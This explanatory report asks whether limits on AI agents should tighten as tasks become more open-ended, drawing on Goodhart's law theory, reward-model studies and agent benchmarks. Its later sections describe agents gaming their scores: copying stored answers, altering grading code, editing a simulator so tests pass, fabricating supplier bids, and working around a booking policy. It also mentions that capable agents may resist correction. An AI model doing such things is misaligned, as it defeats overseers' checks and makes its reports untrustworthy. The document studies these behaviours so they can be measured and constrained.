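# Should constraints on an AI agent tighten as its task becomes more open-ended?

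## What an open-ended task is, and what it means to constrain an agent

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carries out a task by taking actions. It searches files, runs code, sends messages or moves money, then reads the result and chooses its next step. Whoever sets the task can leave many or few decisions to the agent. A company might give it a checklist, or it might give it a target for the quarter and a set of passwords. It is hard to say whether the limits on the agent should become stricter as its task moves from the checklist toward the target, because "open-ended" and "constrained" each have several meanings.

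### Workflows and agents

Much of the vocabulary comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for the AI company in December 2024. In a workflow, program code fixes the order of the steps and the model fills in each one. In an agent, the model itself chooses its next step and its tools, in a loop, until it stops. (A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search or a payment.)

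The simplest workflow in the guide is a chain, in which one model call writes an outline, ordinary code checks it against some criteria, and a second call writes the document. Another kind sorts incoming customer messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, then sends each type to its own process. A developer could map out the steps of either workflow before it runs. A third pattern is harder to map out in advance because a central model decides how to split up the job while it runs, then hands the pieces to other models. Schluntz and Zhang still count this as a workflow, though the model makes a good share of the decisions.

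Commercial products make workflows and agents even harder to tell apart. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents. Of these, 13 were business platforms on which the customer typically builds a workflow and places agent-like actions inside its steps.

Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest approach that works, which is often a single call to the model. Workflows suit well-defined tasks where predictability matters. Agents suit "open-ended problems", where nobody can predict the number of steps or code the path beforehand. Agents cost more to run and their errors can compound, so Anthropic recommends guardrails and extensive testing in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no damage). It also says developers need some level of trust in the model's decisions. Anthropic thus recommends caution with open-ended tasks,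 but it doesn't say that caution should increase as tasks become more open-ended.

Other people use the words differently. Simon Willison, in a blog post about the guide, also titled *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a workflow is any sequence of steps that meets the user's goal, and an agent is what carries it out. Anthropic's definitions are more useful for thinking about constraints because they depend on who picks the next step.

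### Five ways for a task to be open

Open-endedness is how much of a task its author leaves to the agent. At least five things vary here:

- **Success.** The goal can be exact ("make this test pass") or loose ("make customers happier").
- **Path.** Someone can prescribe the steps, or the agent can find its own.
- **Actions.** The agent may have one calculator or the run of a whole computer.
- **Horizon.** The task may take one step or several months. Researchers measure this in steps, in size of output, or in the time a skilled person would need.
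- **Verifiability.** The agent or its overseer may find it easy or hard to check whether the result is right.

A task's length, the freedom it gives the agent, the vagueness of its goal and the reach of its actions often increase together, but they can easily vary separately. A search for a mathematical proof in a formal language can take many paths and may run for days, yet success is exactly defined and a small program can check it. A payroll run has thousands of steps but leaves the agent no choice in any of them. A careless database command is a very short task, but it can affect all of a company's data.

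*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, treats such properties separately. It lists eleven characteristics of a task, including duration, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of taste). It treats how coarse the objective is and how much freedom the agent has to pursue it as further axes. Its example of a subjective task is designing a compelling logo, which needs few tools and little time.

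People who look only at products may miss that the dimensions are separate. To enter the index that Staufer and colleagues compiled, a system had to operate with little oversight, pursue high-level objectives such as "make money", change its environment through tools, and cope with under-specified instructions. Because every system in the index had to meet all four criteria, the dimensions will look like one thing in that sample.

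Unlike the other four items on the list, which describe what the task's author leaves to the agent, verifiability describes what an overseer can find out afterwards. It is included because open-ended tasks tend to be hard to check. But a task can be both open-ended and checkable, so the distinction between openness and verifiability matters a good deal when choosing limits.

### Autonomy: the user's role

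A separate question is how often a person steps in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. It names five levels, each after the role left to the user. To illustrate them, it repeats one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, with the same model, tools and computer at each level.

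1. **Operator.** The user plans and runs the research. The agent suggests search queries or summarizes a report on demand.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take direct control.
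4. **Approver.** The agent comes back only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer.** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that's all.

The scale has caught on enough that *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, includes it alongside two other measures of autonomy, one based on the agent's task performance and the other on its role.

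The request is equally vague at all five levels. A developer can give a very open task to a closely supervised agent, or a trivial one to an agent that nobody watches. The question of how to match constraints to openness makes sense only because the two can be set separately.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which in practice means the range of things an agent can do. In their example, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy but low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback is the reverse. In their view, developers can set the two independently.

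Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, object that in regulated settings such as public administration, an agent's autonomy (how much it does alone) and its agency (what it can reach) can't be set independently. The more an agent does alone, the fewer of its errors a person will catch, so its reach has to shrink to what the model can handle reliably. They rank agency in five levels, from reasoning over supplied text up to making changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They accept high autonomy for a program that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, because it has read-only access to outside sources and can't alter any official record.

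The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Feng and colleagues claim that developers can set the levers separately, while Safin and Balta claim that developers shouldn't raise both at once. Safin and Balta's curves of acceptable combinations are a qualitative sketch, not based on measurements, so they illustrate the coupling without establishing how strong it is.

### Proxies and specification gaming

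The main worry about open-ended tasks is the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Nobody can measure good customer service directly, so a company uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the average rating customers leave after a chat.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built a test around this proxy in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. A model plays a support agent for a startup, with instructions to share a rating link at the end of every conversation. Other models simulate the customers, some friendly and some belligerent. The agent can raise its average rating without serving anyone better by withholding the link from belligerent customers, so the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link with them than with friendly ones.

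Leaving out the link is specification gaming, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define as an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that the developers or users did not intend. Many people call it reward hacking, though some use that name only for gaming during training.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an older definition: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna and colleagues note that the search that finds loopholes also finds welcome surprises, such as Move 37, which human experts hadn't expected the Go program AlphaGo to play against Lee Sedol. They place both kinds of solution on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell them apart. A limit that rules out the loopholes may well rule out some of the good solutions too.

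### One job at three degrees of openness

Customer refunds are a convenient example because the same job appears at both ends of the range. Anthropic mentions refunds under both workflows and support agents, while OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of a decision nuanced enough to justify an agent. Suppose a shop tries three versions of the job.

In version (a), code looks up the order, the model classifies the complaint, code checks the date against a 30-day limit and issues or declines the refund, and the model writes the reply. In version (b), the agent receives one complaint and the refund policy, and settles it however it sees fit. In version (c), the agent gets access to the shop's systems and the instruction "reduce customer losses".

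| | (a) Fixed steps | (b) Free within one case | (c) "Reduce customer losses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Procedure followed | Fair result under the policy | Some figure goes down |
| Path | Set by code | Agent's choice, one case | Agent's choice |
| Actions | Classify, draft a reply | Read records, write to the customer, refund, replace | Whatever the systems allow, including prices and policy pages |
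| Horizon | Seconds | Minutes or hours | Months |
| Checking | Compare log with procedure | Read the case | Figure easy to read, fairness hard to judge |

The instruction in (c) doesn't even define "loss". An agent could reduce losses by hiding the refund form if the word means money paid out in refunds, or by refunding everybody if it means customers who leave.

Something close to version (b) has happened in testing. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.5 describes a simulated airline whose policy forbade changes to the cheapest tickets. The model got around the policy by cancelling the booking and making a new one, or by upgrading the passenger first and then changing the flight. It stopped doing this when the policy stated more clearly that no route to a change was acceptable. The workaround fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition rather well, but it doesn't fit Nishimura-Gasparian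 and colleagues' definition, because the graders expected a refusal and the loophole lowered the model's score.

The closest example of version (c) is a simulation by the company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent that runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, deals with difficult suppliers and customers who demand refunds, and is scored only on the money left at the end. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 and fabricated supplier bids along the way. No real supplier lost anything, but the final balance is the kind of proxy for "run a good business" that version (c) invites.

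### Four families of constraint

A constraint is stronger the more it limits what the agent may do or how hard it may optimize. The shop could constrain version (c) in four different ways.

It could limit the **optimization** by asking for a 5% cut in losses and no more. Designing a system to pursue its goal well enough, rather than as far as possible, is called mild optimization.

A constraint could limit the agent's **actions**. The payment system might reject any refund above $200, and the agent might have no permission to edit the policy page. Such a limit is enforced outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs.

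A constraint could fix the **order of steps**. A state machine lists stages and the permitted moves between them, and code enforces those limits. For instance, the code could block the payment stage until the order lookup is complete.

Or it could rely on **review**, in which a person or another model examines proposed actions or finished work. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which halts the agent at a set step regardless of what it has produced, from escalation, where the agent decides when to stop and ask. Escalation interrupts people less, but it depends on the agent recognizing its own limits.

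These constraints have no common unit. A $200 cap and a weekly review restrict different things, and it isn't obvious which is tighter. Some constraints also make the task itself less open. Fixing enough steps in version (c) turns it into version (a). The question therefore only makes sense for the task as the shop first conceives it, before anyone adds limits.

### The proposal and its rivals

This report examines whether constraints on an agent should tighten as its task becomes more open-ended. The rationale is that a wider choice of strategies probably includes more ways to score well without doing the job. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, proposes a similar rule. It adopts the five autonomy levels and states that higher ones demand "correspondingly more rigorous governance controls". That rule is based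 on how rarely a person steps in, which is related to how open-ended the task is but not the same, as the earlier example of a vague request at all five levels showed.

Three other rules compete with it.

Developers can constrain an agent according to the stakes of its actions. OpenAI advises rating each tool's risk by whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. It also advises pausing for a check or calling in a person before a risky tool runs.

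An agent's constraints can depend on how easily its work can be checked. Tomašev and colleagues argue that easily checked work needs little trust in whoever does it, while work that is hard to check needs either a highly trusted agent or resource-intensive oversight.

Developers can constrain an agent according to its track record. OpenAI wants people to oversee large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", which means basing the initial limit on the stakes and loosening it with experience.

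The rules give different answers in ordinary cases. A $40,000 refund under version (a) is a closed task, so the proposal requires little beyond the fixed steps, while a rule based on stakes requires a person to approve the payment. If version (c) runs in a simulation with no real customers, the proposal requires the tightest limits, even though the stakes rule would require almost none.

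## Why a larger space of strategies makes gaming more likely

The worry about open-ended tasks goes back to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 in writing about monetary policy. Its best-known wording was popularized by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording leaves out how bad the measure becomes, and how soon. If the damage is small or comes late, a shop can give its refund agent plenty of freedom before it needs to worry.

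### When the score is a little wrong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a very simple model:

M = G + error

G is the real value of a strategy, M is its score on the proxy, and the error is the difference between them. Suppose the proxy for a refund agent is its average customer rating. Then M is that rating, and G is how well the agent serves the shop and its customers. The error covers everything else that affects the rating, such as customers' moods or the agent withholding the rating link from angry customers.

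An agent that picks the strategy with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for high error, since either one raises M. The chosen strategy's M is therefore usually higher than its G.

Suppose G and the error are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Their sum, M, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the highest M among 10 strategies averages about 2.18. With 1,000 strategies, the highest draw averages 3.24 and the highest M averages about 4.58.

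*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how much of the gain is real. When G and the error are both normally distributed, G's share of the gain equals its share of the variance, Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)). Here that share is one half, so the real gain is 1.09 with 10 strategies and 2.29 with 1,000.

Searching a hundred times as many strategies roughly doubled both the overstatement and the real gain. Someone who believed the score would get less than they expected but still benefit from the search. If errors always followed this pattern, Goodhart's law would be a weak reason to restrict an agent.

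### When a few errors are enormous

The result is different if the error has a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Height has a light tail, so if two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers together own a billion dollars, one of them almost certainly owns nearly all of it. Similarly, when errors have a heavy tail and real quality doesn't, an extremely high M nearly always comes from an extremely large error and an ordinary G.

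Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of this for options that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of G and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average G of these options falls to the average for options picked at random. If the error is independent of G and light-tailed, and G has no ceiling, the average G grows without limit.

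An exploit in an agent's environment acts much like a heavy tail. Suppose one strategy in 10,000 is an exploit, such as editing the file that records refunds, and outscores every strategy that isn't. The chance that a search over n random strategies includes an exploit is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for 10 candidates, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. The agent picks an exploit whenever the search includes one. The table below adds these exploits to the earlier example, assuming an exploit is worth as much as an average strategy (G = 0).

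| Candidates | Expected M, no exploits | Expected G, no exploits | Chance of an exploit | Expected G, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 63% | 1.00 |

When the space contains exploits, the real value peaks at around 1,000 candidates and then collapses, while the score keeps rising. Someone who tested this agent with 100 candidates would probably have seen nothing wrong.

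A more open-ended task raises the number of strategies an agent can try. If code allows only ten paths through a refund, the agent can't try a thousand. Removing that limit doesn't make the agent search any harder, though, and most of the added strategies may be honest. If the share of exploits falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 as the space grows, the chance that a search over 1,000 candidates finds one falls from 9.5% to about 1%. So a larger space leads to more gaming only if the agent also tries more strategies, or if exploits are more common among the added strategies than among the original ones.

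### Benign, weak and strong forms

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies what can happen as a measure M of a goal G is pushed toward its limit. If there is no Goodhart effect, M stays informative about G even among the top scorers, and G reaches its maximum. In the benign form, the correlation between M and G fades to zero among the top scorers, but G still reaches its maximum. In the weak form, G stays below its maximum. In the strong form, G falls to its minimum.

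The example with two bell curves is a benign case. Among the very best scorers, M barely predicts who is better, but the group is still far above average in G. Adding the exploits makes it a weak case, because G then falls back to average but not below it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used these names differently in 2024, calling the effect strong whenever pushing M further made G worse. If G rises and then falls back to its starting level as M increases, the effect is strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one.

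For G to fall below average, the error generally has to depend on G, with bad strategies having the largest errors. This is plausible for agents, since faking the records produces both a high score and poor service. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyzed one such case and found that G fell to its minimum as the score threshold rose, and fell faster when the error had a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold eventually cuts the expected G to an eighth when the tail exponent is 4, and to a thirty-second when it is 6. A light tail is therefore reassuring only when the error is independent of G.

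A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that a strong correlation between a proxy and the real goal can be misleading. They modelled a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 sampled settings, the proxy and the real goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy score (61,099) had a real value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting in the sample.

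### Four ways for a proxy to come apart

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy is a noisy measure of the goal. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets a decent team, but not as good a team as their heights suggest.

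The next form is causal, where the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, a shop might notice that customers who get long replies are happier, when the real reason is that its staff write long replies only to easy complaints. An agent that pads every reply then won't make customers any happier.

In the extremal form, optimization pushes the agent into situations where the old correlation no longer holds. For example, checking refund claims a bit more strictly catches fraud, but checking them as strictly as possible drives away honest customers. This problem may not show up under weak optimization, which is why Demski and Garrabrant find it especially scary. One proposed remedy is the quantilizer, which picks at random among good options instead of taking the best. In the adversarial form, something intelligent manipulates the proxy on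 purpose, as when an agent rewrites the loss figures.

The adversarial form links a large space to gaming most directly. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and sufficiently rich space is "bound to" contain some strategies of this kind. They are probably right, but the agent might never find one.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a lower bound on how much information about human preferences a proxy must carry before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. The bound is the product of two quantities. The first grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome among all the possible ones. The second is one divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. If that chance is tiny, the designer has to identify a great many safe outcomes to be sure that the agent can reach one of them. For an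 agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer might need to identify millions or billions.

In one example, an agent maintains the code for an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could patch either trick after discovering it, but couldn't list all the tricks beforehand. An agent acting at random would do little harm, since it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

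The main theorem's weakness is that it holds only if the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so that learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes together, and argue that the bound can still be enormous. But the groups remain independent of each other, and a language model that has read a lot about blackouts can surely generalize better than that.

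### Evidence from reward models

The best measurements of Goodhart's law in AI come from reward models. A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use it as a proxy for human judgment when they train chatbots. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when developers optimize too hard against one. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimized against each proxy, either by training the chatbot on the proxy's scores or by generating n answers and keeping the one that scored highest.

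The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized answers differ from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted it to data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

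Independent normal noise can't produce such a fall, as the first worked example shows. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but a proxy that has learned to reward length will keep rewarding it after the extra length stops helping. Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Surprisingly, a chatbot with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion. However, two sizes of 2022 model are weak evidence about capable agents.

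Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also appears in methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

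Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Their formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very closely. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, even if every comparison is relevant to the question. Developers can still use the formula to choose a sensible limit on optimization for the amount of data they have.

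A proxy that does well on a test can also do badly in use. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that reason before they judge with others that answer directly. The models that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test, but they usually did worse than the others once a chatbot was optimizing against them.

These experiments all vary how hard a system optimizes or how good its proxy is, but not how open the task is. They support the claim that stronger optimization can make a proxy fail, which is only half of the case for constraining open-ended tasks.

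### The case for a "principled limit"

Maier, Maier and David (2025) use this theory in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to argue for limiting how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. They say training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because capacity, data and computing time are finite. The objective is itself a proxy, because nobody can write down everything that people want. There is therefore always a gap between what developers intend and what they get. The harm from strong optimization depends on the tail of that gap's distribution, which nobody can calculate without a formula for the real goal. Because the gap can grow in any direction the proxy leaves open, they consider the strong form a plausible default.

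They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that a capable agent would tend to resist correction because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Going past the breaking point could then cause an irreversible loss of control. They conclude that developers need to set a principled limit, either by stopping optimization early or by restricting the model's capacity.

The opening premises are true but establish very little. An image classifier that mislabels a single photo fails to satisfy its objective, but nobody would call that dangerous. The danger depends on the size and kind of gap between what a system does and what its objective requires.

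The evidence on heavy tails is mixed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. This is evidence against heavy tails as the default, at least for small reward models. But Gao and colleagues saw real quality fall anyway, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because error and quality are dependent. In their example, a proxy scores excellent work exactly but scores mediocre work with a large, bell-shaped error. Every error is light-tailed, yet the very highest scores go to mediocre work, and the gain from optimization disappears.

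Maier and colleagues also go further than the theorems support when they write that avoiding the strong form requires the gap to have a thinner tail than the goal. In the first worked example, the two tails are identical and G still rises forever. When a heavy-tailed error is independent of G, optimization returns G to its average, so the effort is wasted but the result is no worse than a random choice.

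In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that theorists can't tell a mild disappointment from a disaster because they usually compare an agent's results with the best possible results. The three propose comparing the results instead with what would have happened without the agent. By that standard, a robot that knocks over a vase has done harm but has not caused a catastrophe.

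The premise about the breaking point has better support. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared cases in which the error was equally small relative to the goal. Further selection became counterproductive at around the top one in 250 candidates when the goal was bounded, but only at about one in four million when it was heavy-tailed. Someone who knew the size of the error but not the shapes of the tails could misjudge the breaking point by a factor of more than ten thousand.

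Still, Gao and colleagues predicted the curve because they had a gold score to check against. A shop can similarly have a person judge a sample of finished refund cases, but this is much harder if the task is to reduce losses over a year.

If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can be sure that a proposed limit lies below it. Marklund and colleagues prove that some level of constraint can beat both no agent and an unlimited one, a result they call Goldilocks' Law, but their proof doesn't show how to find that level. Maier and colleagues want a limit on the AI system as a whole. Their argument supports a tighter limit for open-ended tasks only if openness increases the optimization pressure or makes the errors worse.

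### Where the step from openness to gaming can fail

A language model has learned a lot about what people mean by their requests, so it may recognize an exploit and reject it. The arithmetic of exploits leaves this out, because it assumes that an agent draws strategies at random and keeps whichever scores highest. If the model rejects 99 out of every 100 exploits it finds, the chance of one winning in a search over 10,000 candidates drops from 63% to about 1%. A search 100 times as long would bring the chance back to 63%.

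The agent has to act on the intent as well as understand it. In the simulated airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 respected the ban on ticket changes only once the policy made its intent explicit. Only experiments, not the theory, can show how many exploits a model rejects in practice.

The proxy may also be accurate enough that a larger space of strategies adds little risk. If its error is at most δ in either direction for every strategy the agent could choose, the highest-scoring strategy is at most 2δ worse than the best one available, however many the agent tries. A program that checks formal proofs nearly meets this condition, so an agent can search an enormous space of proofs with little risk that an invalid one wins, though it could still prove the wrong theorem if someone wrote the statement badly. The risk depends on the proxy's worst error over everything the agent can reach, and average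 accuracy is a poor guide to that. Giving the agent access to the checker itself may ruin an otherwise sound proxy.

Finally, an open task may have no score. If a shop asks its agent to "make customers happier" and measures nothing, the agent has no M to maximize and may do what a sensible employee would do. Marklund and colleagues limit their warning to objectives based on outcomes, which they contrast with objectives based directly on actions, such as training a system to imitate people. But a model trained on human ratings, which are themselves a proxy, may carry the flaws of those ratings into every task, including tasks with no score. The agent may also choose its own measure, such as the number of complaints, and start reducing that.

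## Experiments on gaming as tasks grow longer and harder

In most experiments on this question, researchers take a task with an exact score, make it longer or harder, and count how often agents game the score. It is harder to vary how vague the goal is or how many tools the agent has, so the evidence covers only part of what "open-ended" means. Nearly all of it comes from programming and data analysis, where a script can grade the work.

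### Chains of dependent steps

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in a sandbox with a command line, a Python interpreter and a folder of files. It covers four kinds of work: running a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each kind has six steps.

The sandbox contains shortcuts common in ordinary test setups, such as answers stored next to the input files. Software logs every command the agent runs and every file it opens, then applies fixed rules to detect exploits, which include copying a stored answer, skipping a required step and altering the grading code. Thaman scores exploits separately from correctness, so a run can produce the correct answer and still count as an exploit. In one such run, OpenAI's model o3 found a list of answers in a neighbouring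 folder and copied it with two tool calls, while doing the task as intended takes about eight.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. To study length, Thaman joined the steps into chains of up to seven, in which each step needs the output of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The rate rose sharply at five steps, to an average of 8.1%, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

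Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first one the agent can't check. In the data pipeline, the agent spends four steps cleaning data and training a predictive model, and it can inspect each result. In the fifth step, it has to report how well the model performs, and the grader compares the report with the model's results on data the agent has never seen.

The design can't fully separate length from verifiability, because a chain of five is also longer than a chain of four. The results fit Thaman's explanation better, since if every step added a small risk of gaming, the overall rate should have kept climbing at lengths six and seven. But Thaman also built chains from tiny tasks, such as comparing version numbers, and found a similar trend at lower rates (2.3% at length five). The agent can check all of those tasks, which suggests that length has some effect of its own.

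The samples are very small. Each model ran five chains at each length, so its exploit rate at each length can only be a multiple of 20%. The 13 models ran 65 chains of length five in total, and 8.1% of 65 is about five chains. Thaman reports the jump in all four kinds of work, but five exploited chains average little more than one for each kind.

### Harder work with the same shortcuts

The benchmark's comparison of standard and hard tasks is more convincing. The hard versions have two to ten times as much data, more decoys, tighter limits on time and memory, and extra hidden checks. The available shortcuts are the same in both. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones.

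| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't statistically significant on its own, but if each model were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all 13 going up would be about 1 in 8,000. The proportional rise was largest among models whose rates had seemed close to zero. GPT-4o's rate more than quadrupled, while o3's rose by two-thirds. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to behaviour on hard ones.

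The agents had no more freedom on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, but the hard tasks took more work to solve honestly. Thaman concludes that agents turn to exploits when the honest solution becomes complicated enough compared with the shortcut. That seems right but incomplete, because the hard versions changed several things at once. The extra hidden checks made the work harder to verify, and the tighter limits may have made some honest solutions impractical.

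A set of puzzles gives a cleaner test of difficulty. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted two shortcuts, a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's code, in each of three puzzles: Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle. They set five levels of difficulty by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. Software flagged any use of a shortcut, so no one had to judge whether a model had used one. For most of the five models and three puzzles, gaming increased steadily with difficulty.

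Each combination of model, puzzle and level had only 10 runs, so any single rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The Wordle condition is still useful because allowing fewer guesses makes the game both harder and shorter. If gaming rises in that condition, a longer task can't be the reason.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks and five newer agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They put a copy of the solution and the grader's tests in a folder the agent could open. Agents opened the folder more often on harder tasks, even when told to avoid unintended solutions. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how long the models took, so the harder tasks were also the longer ones.

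A larger task can also be easier, which may reduce gaming. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build predictive models from tables of 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. Each table had a flaw that let an agent raise its public test score with a model that would fail on new data. Two language models judged whether each final submission relied on the flaw. The rate of gaming was 70.7% with 100 rows, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the real pattern easier to learn, so agents need the shortcut less. The decline didn't appear in one of the three tasks, where the shortcut probably remained the easiest way to get a high score.

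In another of the three tasks, the labels were coin flips, so honest work could never do better than 50% on new data. The judges found gaming in only 16.3% of cases, although agents should have gamed this task the most if difficulty were all that mattered. The rate was low partly because an agent could look at the test answers without penalty as long as its final submission didn't exploit them. Even so, difficulty seems to matter mainly when there is an easy shortcut around it.

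### Larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) varies the size of the program an agent has to build. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. A second set of tests stays hidden until the end.

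The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables and that it can group the results. A held-out test would require both in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

An agent that passes every visible test and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

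Across roughly 2,000 runs, nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but the gaps grew with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21).

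Test coverage and programming language also varied with task length. Tasks over 25,000 lines were about nine times as long as tasks under 10,000 lines but had almost the same number of visible tests (54 on average, compared with 53), so each test had to cover over 800 lines instead of about 100. Seven of the nine short tasks are in Python, while all the longest are in C or Go. The larger gaps could come from thinner testing or a less forgiving language as well as from length.

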